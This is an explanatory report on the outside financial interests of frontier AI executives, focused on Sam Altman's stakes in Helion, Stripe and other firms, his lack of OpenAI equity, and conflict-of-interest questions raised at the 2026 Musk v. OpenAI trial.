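# Outside investments and indirect financial interests of frontier AI executives

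## What an outside financial interest is and how one comes to light

On 12 May 2026, a lawyer for Elon Musk showed a federal court in Oakland, California, a list of Sam Altman's investments in nine companies that had done business with OpenAI, which Altman runs. The stakes were worth more than $2 billion on 31 December 2025, according to Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026). Altman owns no shares in OpenAI directly.

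OpenAI and its competitors train frontier models, the most capable general AI systems of their day. Training them takes a great deal of electricity, computer chips, data and construction, and some of these companies' executives also own stakes in firms that sell those things. Such firms may become worth more if the AI buildout (the construction of data centres, power supply and chip capacity) goes faster. The same executives negotiate with suppliers for their own companies, and legislators and the public listen to them on how quickly AI will advance and how dangerous it might be.

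In the same month as the hearing, a committee of the US House of Representatives asked Altman about OpenAI's conflict-of-interest policies, and ten Republican state attorneys general asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the sale of shares, to scrutinise the company's documents. Altman denied Musk's claims and testified that he had stepped back from key discussions with companies he had invested in. Six days later the jury rejected the suit because Musk had filed it too late. Fortune (2026) reported that the jury did not decide whether his complaint had merit.

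### The terms

An executive's direct equity is the shares, options or profit units they personally hold in the company they run. An indirect stake is one they hold through another entity, such as a venture fund or a family office (a private firm that manages one person's or family's investments). An executive can have an indirect stake without direct equity. Dina (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI will put its mission before its share price*, reported that Altman confirmed he has no direct equity in OpenAI but does have a "tiny, tiny sliver of exposure" through an old investment in Y Combinator, the start-up incubator he used to run.

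An outside holding is an investment in any company other than the one the executive runs, and it too may be direct or indirect. When a fund owns the shares, its stake can be larger than the executive's own interest. *Sam Altman quietly got $75M from the University of Michigan* (Mathews, 2023) found that the university's endowment had put $75 million into the fourth fund of Hydrazine, Altman's investment firm, after putting $105 million into its second. Part of what those funds earn therefore belongs to the university.

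A related-party transaction is a deal between a company and one of its insiders, or a business in which an insider has a significant interest. *Transactions with related persons, promoters and certain control persons*, a section of the US Code of Federal Regulations, requires a company that files with the SEC to describe any deal above $120,000 in which a director, an executive officer, a large shareholder or a close relative of one has a "direct or indirect material interest". The rule generally doesn't cover an insider whose only interest is a share of the other company, if that insider and the other related persons together own less than ten percent of it. A nine percent stake in a supplier could therefore need no disclosure even if it were very valuable.

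Recusal means stepping back from a decision because of a private interest in its outcome, but how far people step back varies a good deal. Altman owns roughly a third of Helion, a nuclear fusion company that has had dealings with OpenAI. When Musk's lawyer asked him at trial what recusal had meant in those dealings, Altman said it covered "the decision to proceed and the final approval of terms", GeekWire reported. He also testified that in late 2022 he had asked OpenAI's board to explore working with Helion and had vouched for the deal. The two statements are compatible, because a person can propose a deal, argue for it and then leave the room for the vote. Whether that form of recusal is enough is a separate question.

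The remaining term, conflict of interest, causes the most trouble because people hear it as an accusation. The usual definition comes from medicine, where doctors and researchers have long taken money from drug companies. The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest* defines a conflict as a set of circumstances that creates a risk that a secondary interest will unduly influence judgement about a primary one. The primary interest is the person's duty, which for a doctor is to the patient's welfare and for a chief executive is to the good of the company and any mission it has committed to. The secondary interest is usually money, though it can also be recognition or a favour to a friend.

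On this definition the conflict exists whether or not anyone is actually influenced. It describes a person's situation, so "I would never let money affect my decisions" is no answer to it, even when it is true. Nor does proving the conflict prove the bias. The National Academies' reason for drawing the line here is practical. Outsiders can rarely establish motives, and many decisions are close calls for which an honest person and a compromised one could give the same reasons. (Experiments on how side interests affect judgement are a different kind of evidence.)

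Conflicts of interest vary in severity. The National Academies' criteria for the likelihood of undue influence are the value of the secondary interest, the length and closeness of the relationship, and how much discretion the person has. The potential harm depends on what is at stake, how many people the decision affects, and whether someone independent reviews it. Altman's interest in Helion rates high on the first set of criteria because the stake is large, he chaired the company's board for years, and he testified that "a huge percentage" of his time at OpenAI goes into securing energy and computing power. Review by OpenAI's board lessens the concern to the extent that the board was independent and well informed.

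Outside investing can also take time away from an executive's job, a concern the National Academies call a conflict of commitment. Altman was raising money for Hydrazine in the months after ChatGPT's release. OpenAI replied to Mathews that Altman "spends only a small fraction of his time investing", keeps the board informed and follows a process for managing potential conflicts.

### Four ways a holding can gain

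Suppose an executive who runs an AI lab also owns 20% of a private battery maker. Investors last valued the battery maker at $500 million, so the stake is worth $100 million. The numbers are invented.

An executive can profit from sales to their own lab. If the lab buys $50 million of batteries a year from a company the executive partly owns, and the company keeps $10 million of that as profit, the executive's share of the profit might be $2 million. This is the case most people picture, and the easiest to check, because someone can compare the contract price with other suppliers' prices.

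**A higher valuation after a deal or announcement.** This time the lab only signs an option to buy batteries in five years' time, and pays nothing for it. The battery maker shows the agreement to new investors, who put in $100 million at a price that values the company at $1 billion, including their money. They now own 10%, which dilutes the executive's stake from 20% to 18%. That 18% is worth $180 million on paper, $80 million more than the executive's stake was worth before.

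The figures are made up, but that gain is much bigger than the yearly profit from real sales because a valuation counts many years of hoped-for profit at once. Helion has some of the same features. Altman testified that OpenAI had never bought or received any power from it. According to Shopifreaks' *A WSJ report finds Sam Altman sought OpenAI investment in companies* (2026), a summary of reporting by the *Wall Street Journal*, OpenAI obtained rights to buy up to 50 gigawatts of Helion's electricity by 2035, and Helion used the agreement to attract other investors. In response to the questions at trial, Helion said Altman had recused himself from a potential deal between the two companies.

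The lab can profit in this way too. Weinberg reported in *OpenAI Is Making Billions Just by Promising to Buy From Suppliers* that the stock-market listing of the chip maker Cerebras would bring OpenAI a windfall that could eventually exceed $5 billion. When the lab and the executive both own part of a supplier, a rise in its share price benefits both, so the executive's private interest conflicts less with the company's. It may still conflict with the interests of the investors who paid the higher price.

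**Rising demand across the sector.** In this case, the lab and the battery maker do no business with each other. Other AI companies build so many data centres that batteries run short, and investors become willing to pay 40% more for any battery maker. The company is now worth $700 million and the executive's stake $140 million, a gain of $40 million that required no contract, negotiation or board vote.

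Recusal does not address this kind of gain, because there is no decision for the executive to step back from. Any influence the executive has over it comes through the lab's total spending and through public statements about how much computing power the world will need. This kind of gain therefore matters more than the others in judging whether outside holdings colour what executives say about AI, and it is also the hardest to measure. Mathur (2026), in *Nuclear startup Helion hits $15.5 billion valuation in latest funding round*, linked the rise in Helion's valuation from $5.4 billion in January 2025 to surging demand for electricity from AI data centres. But in the same period Helion had announced that its test machine reached temperatures above 150 million degrees Celsius, and it was exploring a larger arrangement with OpenAI. Nobody outside the funding round can say how much each of these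 factors contributed to the extra $10 billion.

**The lab buys the company or invests in it.** If the lab buys the whole battery maker for $800 million, the executive receives $160 million, which is $60 million more than the stake was worth at the old valuation. If the lab pays in cash, the executive now has cash instead of shares in a private company. If it pays in its own shares, an executive who had no direct equity in the lab now has some. The lab might instead invest $200 million for a fifth of the company. That also values the existing shares at $800 million, so the executive's employer has set the value of the executive's stake. According to Shopifreaks' summary, the *Journal* reported that Altman asked OpenAI to lead an investment of roughly $500 million in Helion, and that OpenAI refused.

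### Which way a holding points

Not every outside holding rewards optimism about AI. A firm that sells protection against AI-driven fraud or hacking may do better when its customers are more frightened, and an executive who owned part of it would gain by talking up the danger. Other holdings give an executive little reason to talk AI up or down. The second-largest stake on the Oakland list was in Stripe, a payment processor whose business presumably depends far more on online commerce in general than on how many data centres are built next year.

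An executive can also profit from delay if it falls on a competitor. Musk owns xAI, which competes directly with OpenAI, as Fortune (2026) noted when the trial opened. He wanted the court to remove Altman and was challenging the restructuring that had turned OpenAI into a more conventional business. According to The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit*, a ruling that unwound the restructuring would have put OpenAI's governance and its ability to raise capital in doubt. Musk presented himself in court as the defender of OpenAI's original safety mission, and he may have meant it, but he also stood to gain. The incentive each holding creates therefore needs to be worked out separately, by asking what event would raise the holding's value and whether the executive can make that event more likely.

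### Where the facts come from

Most of the companies concerned are private and do not have to publish lists of their shareholders. Fortune (2024) described the sources of Altman's wealth as relatively opaque, and noted that Bloomberg's estimate left out closely held companies that do not disclose his stake. An executive's wealth is far easier to trace when it is mostly shares in his own listed company. Public knowledge of outside interests comes from a handful of sources, listed here roughly from most to least reliable.

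1. **Share registrations.** Before it sells shares to the public, a company files a registration document, the S-1, and can face legal liability for false statements in it. The SEC has confirmed that the S-1 must include related-party transactions. Filings of this kind showed that Altman's holdings in Reddit were worth more than $600 million on the day it listed in 2024. OpenAI's own registration is no help yet. The company filed it confidentially in June 2026, according to ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026), and Altman has since ruled out a listing that year.

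2. **Court exhibits.** These often come from a party's own records, and the other side can challenge them. Their weakness is selection, since a lawyer with a case to win chooses what to show. They also go out of date. The Oakland list gave values for the end of 2025, and five months later investors paid nearly three times Helion's previous price.

3. **Tax forms.** American nonprofits, OpenAI's parent among them, must make their annual returns public, including officers' pay and certain dealings with insiders. The returns appear late and cover only the nonprofit's side. Executives' personal tax returns stay private.

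4. **Sworn testimony.** Lying under oath is a crime and cross-examination is a real test, but witnesses forget, and they have their own interests to protect. For the size of a stake, a document is better. For who proposed a deal and who was in the room, testimony may be all there is.

5. **Press investigations.** The quality varies enormously. Mathews worked from fund filings and from records she obtained under a freedom-of-information request, which makes her findings about as solid as the documents. The *Journal*'s estimate that Altman's holdings in early 2024 were worth at least $2.8 billion, which Fortune (2025) repeated, is harder for a reader to check. That does not make it wrong. The *Journal* reported on Altman's efforts to bring OpenAI and Helion together in April 2026, and his testimony a month later confirmed that he had raised Helion with OpenAI's board, though it did not settle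 every detail of the report.

Unsworn statements by executives and their companies rank below all of these when they are the only evidence, although an admission against the speaker's interest deserves more weight than a denial.

The two best sources leave out companies that have no dealings with the executive's own company. Registrations report an insider's deals with the company that files them, and the Oakland exhibit listed only companies that had dealt with OpenAI. Altman has said that his venture funds have invested in more than 400 companies. Any of them that would grow with the whole sector but have never signed an agreement with OpenAI appear on neither kind of list, so the public depends on journalists and on what Altman chooses to disclose to learn about them.

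## Sam Altman's statement that he owns no OpenAI equity

On 16 May 2023 Altman testified about AI regulation to a panel of the U.S. Senate Judiciary Committee. According to the official transcript, *Senate Hearing 118-037*, Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses what rules they would impose if they were in charge, and Altman proposed a licensing agency, safety standards and independent audits. Kennedy asked whether Altman would be qualified to administer those rules, and Altman said he loved his current job. Kennedy then asked whether he made a lot of money. "No," Altman replied. "I'm paid enough for health insurance. I have no equity in OpenAI." Kennedy told him he needed a lawyer or an agent, and Altman said he was doing the job because he loved it.

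Three years later Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, used that answer in court to attack Altman's honesty. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that Molo faulted Altman for not telling the senators about his indirect interest in OpenAI.

The reported figures support what Altman said about his pay. *OpenAI may soon be the most valuable private company* (Burleigh, 2025) gives his salary as $73,546 in 2022 and $76,001 in a later year. The *Wall Street Journal* put it at $66,000 for 2024, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman's outside bets raise fresh conflict questions as OpenAI nears IPO* (2026). These are very low salaries for the head of a company worth $27 billion in mid-2023. Altman's "No" is harder to defend, because he was already rich from investments in other companies. But Kennedy did not ask about those investments, and his question came right after an exchange about Altman's current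 job, so the natural reading is that he meant what OpenAI paid.

### The indirect stakes

The accuracy of Altman's "no equity" statement depends on whether an indirect stake counts. He had an interest through Y Combinator, which owns part of OpenAI, but no evidence has emerged that he ever held OpenAI shares, options or profit units in his own name.

Five weeks after the hearing, Robison (2023) reported in *Sam Altman says he doesn’t need equity in $27 billion OpenAI* that all Altman stood to gain was an "immaterial" fraction of his initial investment through Y Combinator. Few people seem to have noticed. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher who had testified beside Altman in May, wrote that December that the no-equity statement was "only half the truth". Marcus thought Altman should have disclosed the indirect stake, which he guessed might be worth tens of millions of dollars.

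The size of the stake is uncertain. Gruber (2026), a technology writer who quoted Marcus's criticism, heard from one unnamed source that Y Combinator owns about 0.6% of OpenAI, which would be worth just over $5 billion at OpenAI's valuation of $852 billion. Altman's portion of that holding is not public. If, for illustration, he were entitled to 1% of it, his interest would be worth about $51 million today. That is about thirty times the $1.6 million it would have been worth at the 2023 valuation of $27 billion, ignoring any dilution since. "Immaterial" could therefore have been a fair word at the time of the hearing, and "tiny sliver", the phrase Altman used in 2026, could still be fair as a description of his percentage of OpenAI, but not of the growth in its dollar value.

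Altman once had another indirect stake, which Burleigh described as a "quite insignificant" holding through a venture fund backed by the investment firm Sequoia and associated with Y Combinator. An OpenAI spokesperson had told TechCrunch that the stake was less than a fraction of a percent and had already been sold for an undisclosed amount. At the trial in May 2026, Altman confirmed that he holds an indirect interest through Y Combinator, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). The earlier account alone would suggest that he had nothing left by 2025, so most likely he had two separate interests and sold only the one in the Sequoia-backed fund.

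Altman's Senate answer was therefore true of direct equity but left out his indirect interest, which he could have disclosed in one more sentence. Tech Brew's *Altman's day in court* went further, saying he had denied having an equity stake when "it now appears, he did", which makes it sound as if the stake was first discovered at the trial. Altman told the court that he had fully disclosed his conflicts and had recused himself where appropriate. His lawyers filed a brief that called Molo's cross-examination "a parade of unsubstantiated allegations". The two sides don't dispute the basic facts of this allegation, but they disagree about whether leaving out a small indirect interest was deceptive, and the jury never had to decide that question.

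Altman also owned part of Helion and other companies whose fortunes might depend on AI, and he gave no hint of these holdings in his exchange with Kennedy. To anyone judging his advice to the Senate, these omissions probably mattered more than that of his Y Combinator stake.

### Why he took no shares, and the fund in his name

Altman usually attributes his lack of equity to the rules for OpenAI's board. A nonprofit governed the company, and most of its directors had to be disinterested, meaning they had no stake in the business. Altman sat on the board, and taking no shares let him count towards that majority. Robison reported that Altman told a conference in June 2023 he had wondered about taking a single share so that he would "never have to answer this question again".

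This explanation made any other financial tie to OpenAI more sensitive, and it looked bad that Altman, rather than OpenAI, legally owned the OpenAI Startup Fund. OpenAI had launched the venture fund at the end of 2021, with $175 million from Microsoft and other investors, to back young AI companies. Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to dismiss Altman in November 2023, complained on the podcast *The TED AI Show* in May 2024 that he had not told the board he owned the fund, even as he presented himself as an independent director with no financial interest in the company.

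OpenAI said in February 2024 that it had put the OpenAI Startup Fund in Altman's name because, given the company's unusual structure, that was the easiest way to start quickly, and that it had always meant the arrangement to be temporary. It also said Altman had no personal investment or financial interest in the fund. That spring, SEC filings showed that control had passed to Ian Hathaway, who had co-managed the fund since 2021, according to The Decoder's *Sam Altman has handed over control of OpenAI Startup Fund*.

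A person can own a venture fund on paper without having a financial interest in it. Outside investors typically put up nearly all the money and receive most of the gains. The general partner chooses the investments and usually keeps about a fifth of the profit, known as carried interest, but its owner can sign that share away. By 2024 the OpenAI Startup Fund had more than $325 million in gross assets. If all its growth since launch was profit, the usual fifth would be about $30 million. OpenAI's denial implies that Altman was due none of this, which the fund's partnership agreement would confirm or refute.

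OpenAI's explanation plausibly accounts for why Altman's name was on the fund, although more than two years is a long time for a temporary arrangement. It doesn't address Toner's complaint that the board did not know.

### The reported 7% grant

In September 2024, OpenAI was planning to turn its business into a more conventional for-profit company, and Bloomberg reported that OpenAI might give Altman a 7% stake. At the $150 billion valuation OpenAI was seeking from investors, that stake would have been worth $10.5 billion. *Sam Altman could be in for a massive payday* (Smith, 2024) cites estimates that put his entire net worth at the time between $1 billion and $2 billion.

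Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, responded that the directors had discussed whether giving Altman equity would benefit the company and its mission, but had not discussed specific figures or made a decision. Hu reported that statement in *OpenAI chair says board has discussed equity compensation for CEO Sam Altman*, alongside Altman's earlier reason for taking no shares. Altman told employees the same day that reports of a stake worth billions were "just not true". Taylor's account confirms that the reports had some basis, but it is consistent with Altman's denial, since a board can discuss whether to grant equity before anyone proposes a 7% stake.

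The pressure seems to have come from investors. Altman and OpenAI's finance chief both told staff that investors were concerned about his lack of equity, according to *Sam Altman denies reports he will get a gargantuan equity stake* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024). Investors normally want a chief executive to lose money when they do. *Why investors want startup founders to own equity* (Goldman, Hays and Kopytoff, 2024) quotes Andy Harrison, who runs the venture firm S32, as saying, "Typically, you'd be concerned if the CEO didn't have aligned interest." A 7% stake would have been ordinary for the industry. A pay consultant said in the same article that male founders whose companies had raised more than $90 million held a median of about 6.5%, and Mark Zuckerberg owned 28.2% of Facebook when it filed to go public.

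A person familiar with the discussions told Goldman and colleagues that Altman was resisting. He reportedly said that anyone who did not understand "the intrinsic motivation of getting to helpful AGI faster" shouldn't be investing. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most work as well as people can.) A former employee suspected that Altman was just waiting for the new structure to settle before letting the board and shareholders make an offer, but events so far have not supported this.

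OpenAI completed its restructuring in October 2025. Microsoft received a 27% stake, worth about $135 billion, and Altman received nothing, according to PYMNTS's *Sam Altman to Receive No Stake in OpenAI’s New Structure* (2025), which cited Reuters. No grant has become public since. In an interview with *Vanity Fair* published in October 2026, Altman confirmed that he still had no direct equity. OpenAI's S-1 will be a firmer check once it is public, because it must state how many shares each director and top executive owns.

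Altman now says that taking no equity was a mistake. He told *Vanity Fair* that most people do not think about the world that way, and he called his lack of shares "this big trust-destroying thing", Dina reported. In 2023 he had offered his lack of equity as a sign that he was not in it for the money, but by 2026 many people had concluded that he must be making money some other way.

### What he owns instead

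The list of nine companies that Molo showed the court is the best public record of Altman's outside financial interests. Reuters named all nine but gave values for only some.

| Company | Business | Altman's holding on 31 December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Helion | Nuclear fusion | $1.7 billion |
| Stripe | Payments and financial software | $633 million |
| Retro Biosciences | Anti-ageing drugs | $258 million |
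| Cerebras | AI chips | $3.2 million |
| Reddit | Online forums | Sold by the end of 2025 |
| Degree, known as Lattice | Staff-management software | No value reported |
| Humane | AI devices | No value reported |
| Software Applications | AI software | No value reported |
| Trialspark, now Formation Bio | AI-assisted drug development | No value reported |

The four reported values total about $2.6 billion, and Helion makes up roughly two-thirds of that. Molo also raised Cerebras's $10 billion computing deal with OpenAI, but Altman's Cerebras stake is only about 0.1% of the total. The size of a company's contract with OpenAI is thus a poor guide to the value of Altman's stake in that company.

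Estimates of Altman's total holdings vary widely. The *Journal*'s figure for early 2024 was at least $2.8 billion, while Burleigh put his net worth at only $1.9 billion in August 2025 and Forbes estimated $4 billion the following May. The figures differ partly because they measure different things. The *Journal* counted holdings that Altman controlled, and some of the money in his funds belongs to outside investors such as the University of Michigan. Net worth also subtracts debts, and outsiders who estimate it can easily miss private stakes. The estimates also go out of date quickly. At the price investors paid for Helion in 2026, his stake in that company alone would be worth more than $4 billion.

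Altman built the portfolio from small, early investments. Burleigh reported that Altman put $100,000 into Airbnb in 2008 and another $100,000 into Uber. His later investments have been far larger and more concentrated, with $375 million in Helion and $180 million in Retro.

The *Journal* reported that Altman had also pledged some of his start-up shares as collateral for a line of credit with JPMorgan and had used the credit to fund further investments, according to Business Today. Such a loan is useful to someone with a $66,000 salary and a fortune in private companies. Shares in private companies are hard to sell, and selling them usually means paying tax on the gain. Borrowing against them provides cash straight away and lets the owner keep the shares.

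Borrowing against shares also makes the owner more sensitive to valuations. Suppose an investor with $1 billion in start-up shares borrows $200 million against them and puts it into more start-ups. (These figures are invented, because any the *Journal* has for Altman's own credit line are not public.) The investor now has $1.2 billion in shares, but a net worth of still $1 billion. If every holding rises by half, the investor gains $600 million, compared with $500 million without the loan. If every holding falls by half, the investor loses $600 million, the remaining shares are worth $600 million, and the bank may demand repayment or more collateral while prices are low.

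A shareholder who borrows against start-up shares can benefit from a higher valuation long before selling them. When new investors value the start-up more highly, its existing shares may support a bigger loan, which the owner can spend on something else. Nobody has reported which shares Altman pledged as collateral. If they include shares in a company that deals with OpenAI, an announcement that raises that company's valuation could give him more money to invest within months.

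### Two readings of having no equity

On the favourable reading, Altman has given up by far the largest financial reason he could have had to hurry. At OpenAI's $852 billion valuation, a 7% stake would be worth about $60 billion before any dilution, or about fifteen times Forbes's estimate of his whole fortune. A chief executive with that much in company shares would lose a lot of money if delaying a product over a safety concern hurt the share price, while Altman would lose almost nothing. He told *Vanity Fair* that OpenAI was ready to grow revenue more slowly than it could, and that if the share price falls after a listing, "then it falls". Owning no shares makes that easier to say, which on this reading is the purpose of the arrangement.

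Altman's lack of equity could also be a reason for suspicion. If he cannot get much richer through OpenAI's shares, his outside holdings are his main way to get richer, and some of those companies want OpenAI's business. Business Today noted that public company boards typically restrict their top executives' outside investments and pay them largely in shares, which limits this problem. Altman got no shares and kept a portfolio on the scale of a large venture firm, and its size also makes his interests harder to track.

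A hypothetical deal shows how owning equity changes a chief executive's incentives. Suppose OpenAI pays a supplier $100 million more than a fair price, and its chief executive owns 30% of the supplier. Ignoring tax, a chief executive with no OpenAI shares gains $30 million and loses nothing. One with 7% of OpenAI gains the same $30 million but bears $7 million of the overpayment, for a net gain of $23 million. A normal founder's stake would therefore leave a bad deal profitable for the person arranging it, but the profit would be trivial next to a $60 billion holding that a scandal could damage. Investors who wanted Altman to own shares therefore had a reasonable point, though their main concern was presumably the value of their own shares.

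Both readings can be right because they mostly concern different decisions. Having no equity weakens Altman's motive to rush OpenAI's products for the sake of its valuation. It does not stop him from favouring a supplier he partly owns, and it removes a possible deterrent, since he has no OpenAI shares that a bad deal could devalue. Owning shares would have given him less to gain from side deals and much more to gain from speed. Someone mainly worried about safety might well prefer the current arrangement, while an investor mainly worried about waste would not.

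Altman may also have reasons to hurry besides money. The remark about "getting to helpful AGI faster", if Goldman and colleagues' source had it right, suggests that he wants speed for its own sake. In 2023 he said he got plenty of "selfish benefit" from the job, including impact and interesting conversations. Paul Graham, a Y Combinator co-founder who mentored Altman, gave the *New York Times* two explanations for why Altman would work on something that wouldn't make him richer: he probably had enough money already, and "he likes power". When *Vanity Fair* asked Altman whether he did it for power, he said that "would be closer to true", and that he wanted the most interesting and impactful job in the world. Disclosing his shareholdings would not reveal these motives, and he would still have them if he sold everything he owned.

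Altman's outside holdings may still add a financial motive for speed, to the extent that they gain from the AI buildout. Stripe and Retro probably gain little. Cerebras gains a great deal, but Altman's stake in it is small. Helion is the only remaining holding with a reported value that might add a substantial motive.

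## Altman's energy holdings in Helion and Oklo

Helion, a company in Everett, Washington, is trying to build the world's first fusion power plant. Fusion joins light atoms, as the sun does, while today's nuclear plants use fission, which splits heavy atoms. On Earth, fusion takes temperatures of around 100 million degrees Celsius. At that heat the fuel becomes a plasma, an electrically charged gas, which most designs hold in place with magnets.

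Most fusion companies plan to use the heat from fusion to make steam and drive a turbine, but Helion wants to generate electricity without steam. *Sam Altman’s fusion startup Helion Energy hits 150 million degree plasma temperature* (Blum, 2026) describes a machine in which two clouds of plasma collide and magnets squeeze them until fusion starts. The reaction changes the plasma's magnetic field, which drives an electric current through the machine's coils. David Kirtley, Helion's chief executive, told Blum that the design lets Helion build smaller machines and move faster than its competitors.

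No fusion company has yet sold any electricity. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), no private company had reached scientific breakeven, the point at which fusion releases as much energy as it took to heat the fuel, by March 2026. A power plant has to do considerably better, because it also loses energy in its magnets and in capturing the output. Helion's record temperature shows that its fuel got hot enough, but not that the company got more energy out than it put in.

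NEI Magazine, a nuclear trade publication, called Helion's plan to supply the grid by 2028 highly improbable. John Slough, the co-founder who came up with Helion's original concept, now calls its aspirations "physically implausible". Troy Carter, who directs fusion research at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, has complained that nobody can assess the company's performance unless it publishes its experimental results. Kirtley said in February 2026 that Helion was still on schedule for 2028, though it was "going to be hard". By June, the company said its first plant would not reach full power before 2029 or 2030, and *Helion quietly shifts goalpost on fusion energy* (Neuhauser, 2026) reported further hedging in September.

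Helion has no revenue, so its valuation depends on what investors expect it to earn later. A test result, a new customer or a well-known backer can therefore change that valuation substantially, and OpenAI could be both a customer and a backer.

### From a first investment to the Microsoft contract

Altman testified that he was friends with Helion's founders and first invested in 2015, though the *Wall Street Journal* dates his shareholding to 2014. Both dates precede OpenAI's founding, so he can't have chosen Helion for the business OpenAI might bring it. GeekWire reported that he became Helion's chairman in 2015, shortly after recruiting it into Y Combinator.

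In 2021, Altman personally put $375 million into Helion's $500 million funding round. He had been OpenAI's chief executive for two years, but ChatGPT was still a year away, and few investors were buying energy companies because of AI.

In May 2023 Microsoft agreed to buy at least 50 megawatts of power from Helion's first plant, starting in 2028. Fortune (2023) reported that Robert Rosner, a physicist at the University of Chicago, called this "the most audacious thing I've ever heard". Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the company would not have signed unless it was optimistic about the engineering. The plant, called Orion, is now under construction in Malaga, Washington, near a Microsoft data centre campus.

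Helion's first customer, Microsoft, was also one of OpenAI's largest investors, and Altman dealt with it constantly as head of OpenAI while chairing Helion. No evidence has emerged that he used one relationship to help the other. Microsoft had its own reasons to want clean power, and Helion also found a customer with no stake in OpenAI. Mathur reported that the steelmaker Nucor agreed later that year to develop a 500-megawatt fusion plant with Helion.

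### OpenAI's agreements with Helion

Altman suggested Helion to OpenAI's board in late 2022, before Microsoft signed with the company. OpenAI signed its first agreement with Helion in 2024, while Altman was still Helion's chairman. In court, he described the agreement as "a way for us to have the opportunity" to buy power in the future.

In March 2026, Axios reported, from a single unnamed source, that OpenAI was in advanced talks on a second agreement, which would guarantee it a share of Helion's output, initially 12.5%. The talks centred on 5 gigawatts by 2030 and 50 gigawatts by 2035. Many conditions were still open, including where Helion would generate the power. OpenAI declined to comment. The talks presumably led to the right to buy up to 50 gigawatts that the *Journal* reported in April.

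Orion's planned output is 50 megawatts, so supplying 5 gigawatts would take 100 plants of its size, and 50 gigawatts would take 1,000. If OpenAI's 5 gigawatts were 12.5% of Helion's production, Helion would need 40 gigawatts by 2030, or 800 Orions. Having even one by then would be a good result. Helion plans to make its machines on an assembly line, and later plants could be larger, but the agreement is not a forecast of how much electricity Helion will produce.

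The agreement makes more sense as an option. A right to buy commits OpenAI to little if the power never arrives, and it could be valuable if Helion succeeds and electricity is scarce. Helion benefits immediately because it can tell investors, as the *Journal* reported it did, that one of the world's best-known companies might buy all the power it can produce. Neither the price of the power nor what OpenAI gave in return for the right is public, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI got a good deal.

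Other AI companies have also made deals with fusion firms, so such a deal is not suspicious in itself. Google, for example, has agreed to buy 200 megawatts from Commonwealth Fusion Systems, Helion's main rival. But the 50-gigawatt figure is 250 times as large, and Altman, the buyer's chief executive, owns roughly a third of the seller, Helion.

### The request to SoftBank

In January 2025, Helion announced that it had raised $425 million at a valuation of $5.425 billion, including the new investment (Helion, 2025). Altman took part in the round, as did SoftBank's Vision Fund 2, a first-time investor in Helion.

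SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, was negotiating a $40 billion investment in OpenAI around the same time. The *Journal* reported that Altman had asked SoftBank to back Helion as well. SoftBank's chief executive, Masayoshi Son, handled the Helion deal personally, which surprised some of his staff, according to Business Today's account of the article.

This episode has had less attention than OpenAI's own dealings with Helion, but it is harder to police in one respect. An investor who wants good terms from OpenAI has a reason to agree when OpenAI's chief executive asks them to invest in Helion, and might expect a concession from OpenAI in return. Because OpenAI was not a party to the Helion investment, its board would have no Helion contract to review, and a recusal policy that covers only deals between OpenAI and Helion would not apply.

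No public evidence shows that SoftBank asked for or received any such concession, and it may have invested simply because it liked Helion. Lightspeed Venture Partners, a large American venture firm, joined the same round, and SoftBank's fund invested again in 2026 at nearly three times the valuation. The second investment is some evidence of enthusiasm for Helion, although by then SoftBank had even more reason to stay on good terms with Altman.

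### The proposal that OpenAI invest

The most serious allegation about Helion comes from an April 2026 *Journal* article by Berber Jin and Kate Clark, which the House Oversight Committee (2026) quoted in its letter to Altman the following month. They reported that Helion had fallen behind on its promise to demonstrate an energy breakthrough, was running short of cash, and hoped to raise about $1 billion. Altman proposed that OpenAI invest roughly half of that at a valuation of about $35 billion, more than six times Helion's previous valuation.

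OpenAI employees who reviewed the proposal doubted that Helion's technology would work. Some stayed out of a Slack channel the company had set up to discuss the $500 million investment, because they worried their messages might end up in court. Some of the people who should have debated the investment were therefore afraid to put their arguments in writing, but that doesn't prove they thought the deal was improper. Musk had been suing OpenAI since 2024, and anyone there who wrote about Altman's finances could expect a lawyer to read it.

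OpenAI turned down the investment. The *Journal* reported that Altman had recused himself from formal decisions about Helion, and Helion has also said that he stepped back.

Altman's Helion stake was worth about $1.65 billion in late 2025 according to GeekWire's report on the trial records, and $1.7 billion according to Reuters. Helion's most recent valuation at the time was $5.425 billion, so he owned between 30% and 31% of the company. In court he agreed that he owned "roughly one-third", which is a little high if all the shares had the same value. The calculations below use 31%.

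The new shares would have slightly diluted Altman's 31% stake in Helion. If the $35 billion valuation included the $1 billion of new money, the existing shares would have been worth $34 billion and his stake about $10.5 billion. His paper wealth would have risen by almost $9 billion. OpenAI would have received about 1.4% of Helion for its $500 million.

In June, Helion raised $465 million without OpenAI, from investors led by the venture firm Thrive Capital, at a valuation of $15.5 billion including the new money (Helion, 2026). The existing shares were therefore worth about $15 billion, and Altman's 31% of them about $4.7 billion. If he bought none of the new shares, his stake fell to about 30%. Helion did not name him among the investors.

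| Helion's valuation | Status | Altman's stake on paper |
|---|---|---|
| $5.4 billion | Funding round of January 2025 | About $1.7 billion |
| $15.5 billion | Funding round of June 2026 | About $4.7 billion |
| About $35 billion | Proposed to OpenAI, which refused | About $10.5 billion |

All these figures are rough. Employees' share options would reduce Altman's percentage, as would any warrants, which are rights to buy new shares at a fixed price. New investors in a start-up usually get better terms than earlier ones, such as being repaid first if the company is sold at a low price, so valuing every share at the newest price overstates what the older shares are worth. Altman also could not sell a third of Helion at close to these prices, because a sale by a chief backer would alarm other investors.

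The $35 billion valuation that Altman proposed to OpenAI implied a share price about 2.3 times what Thrive and the other investors paid in the June round a few months later. At the June price, the Helion stake that OpenAI would have bought for $500 million was worth about $220 million. On this evidence, the staff who doubted the proposal seem to have been right, at least about the price.

Helion might have deserved a higher price with $1 billion in the bank and OpenAI as a lead investor, since it would have been a stronger company than the one that raised $465 million without OpenAI. The $35 billion may also have been an opening figure that Altman expected OpenAI to negotiate down. It is doubtful that these points could justify more than double the price, but they would be easier to judge if OpenAI released its staff's review.

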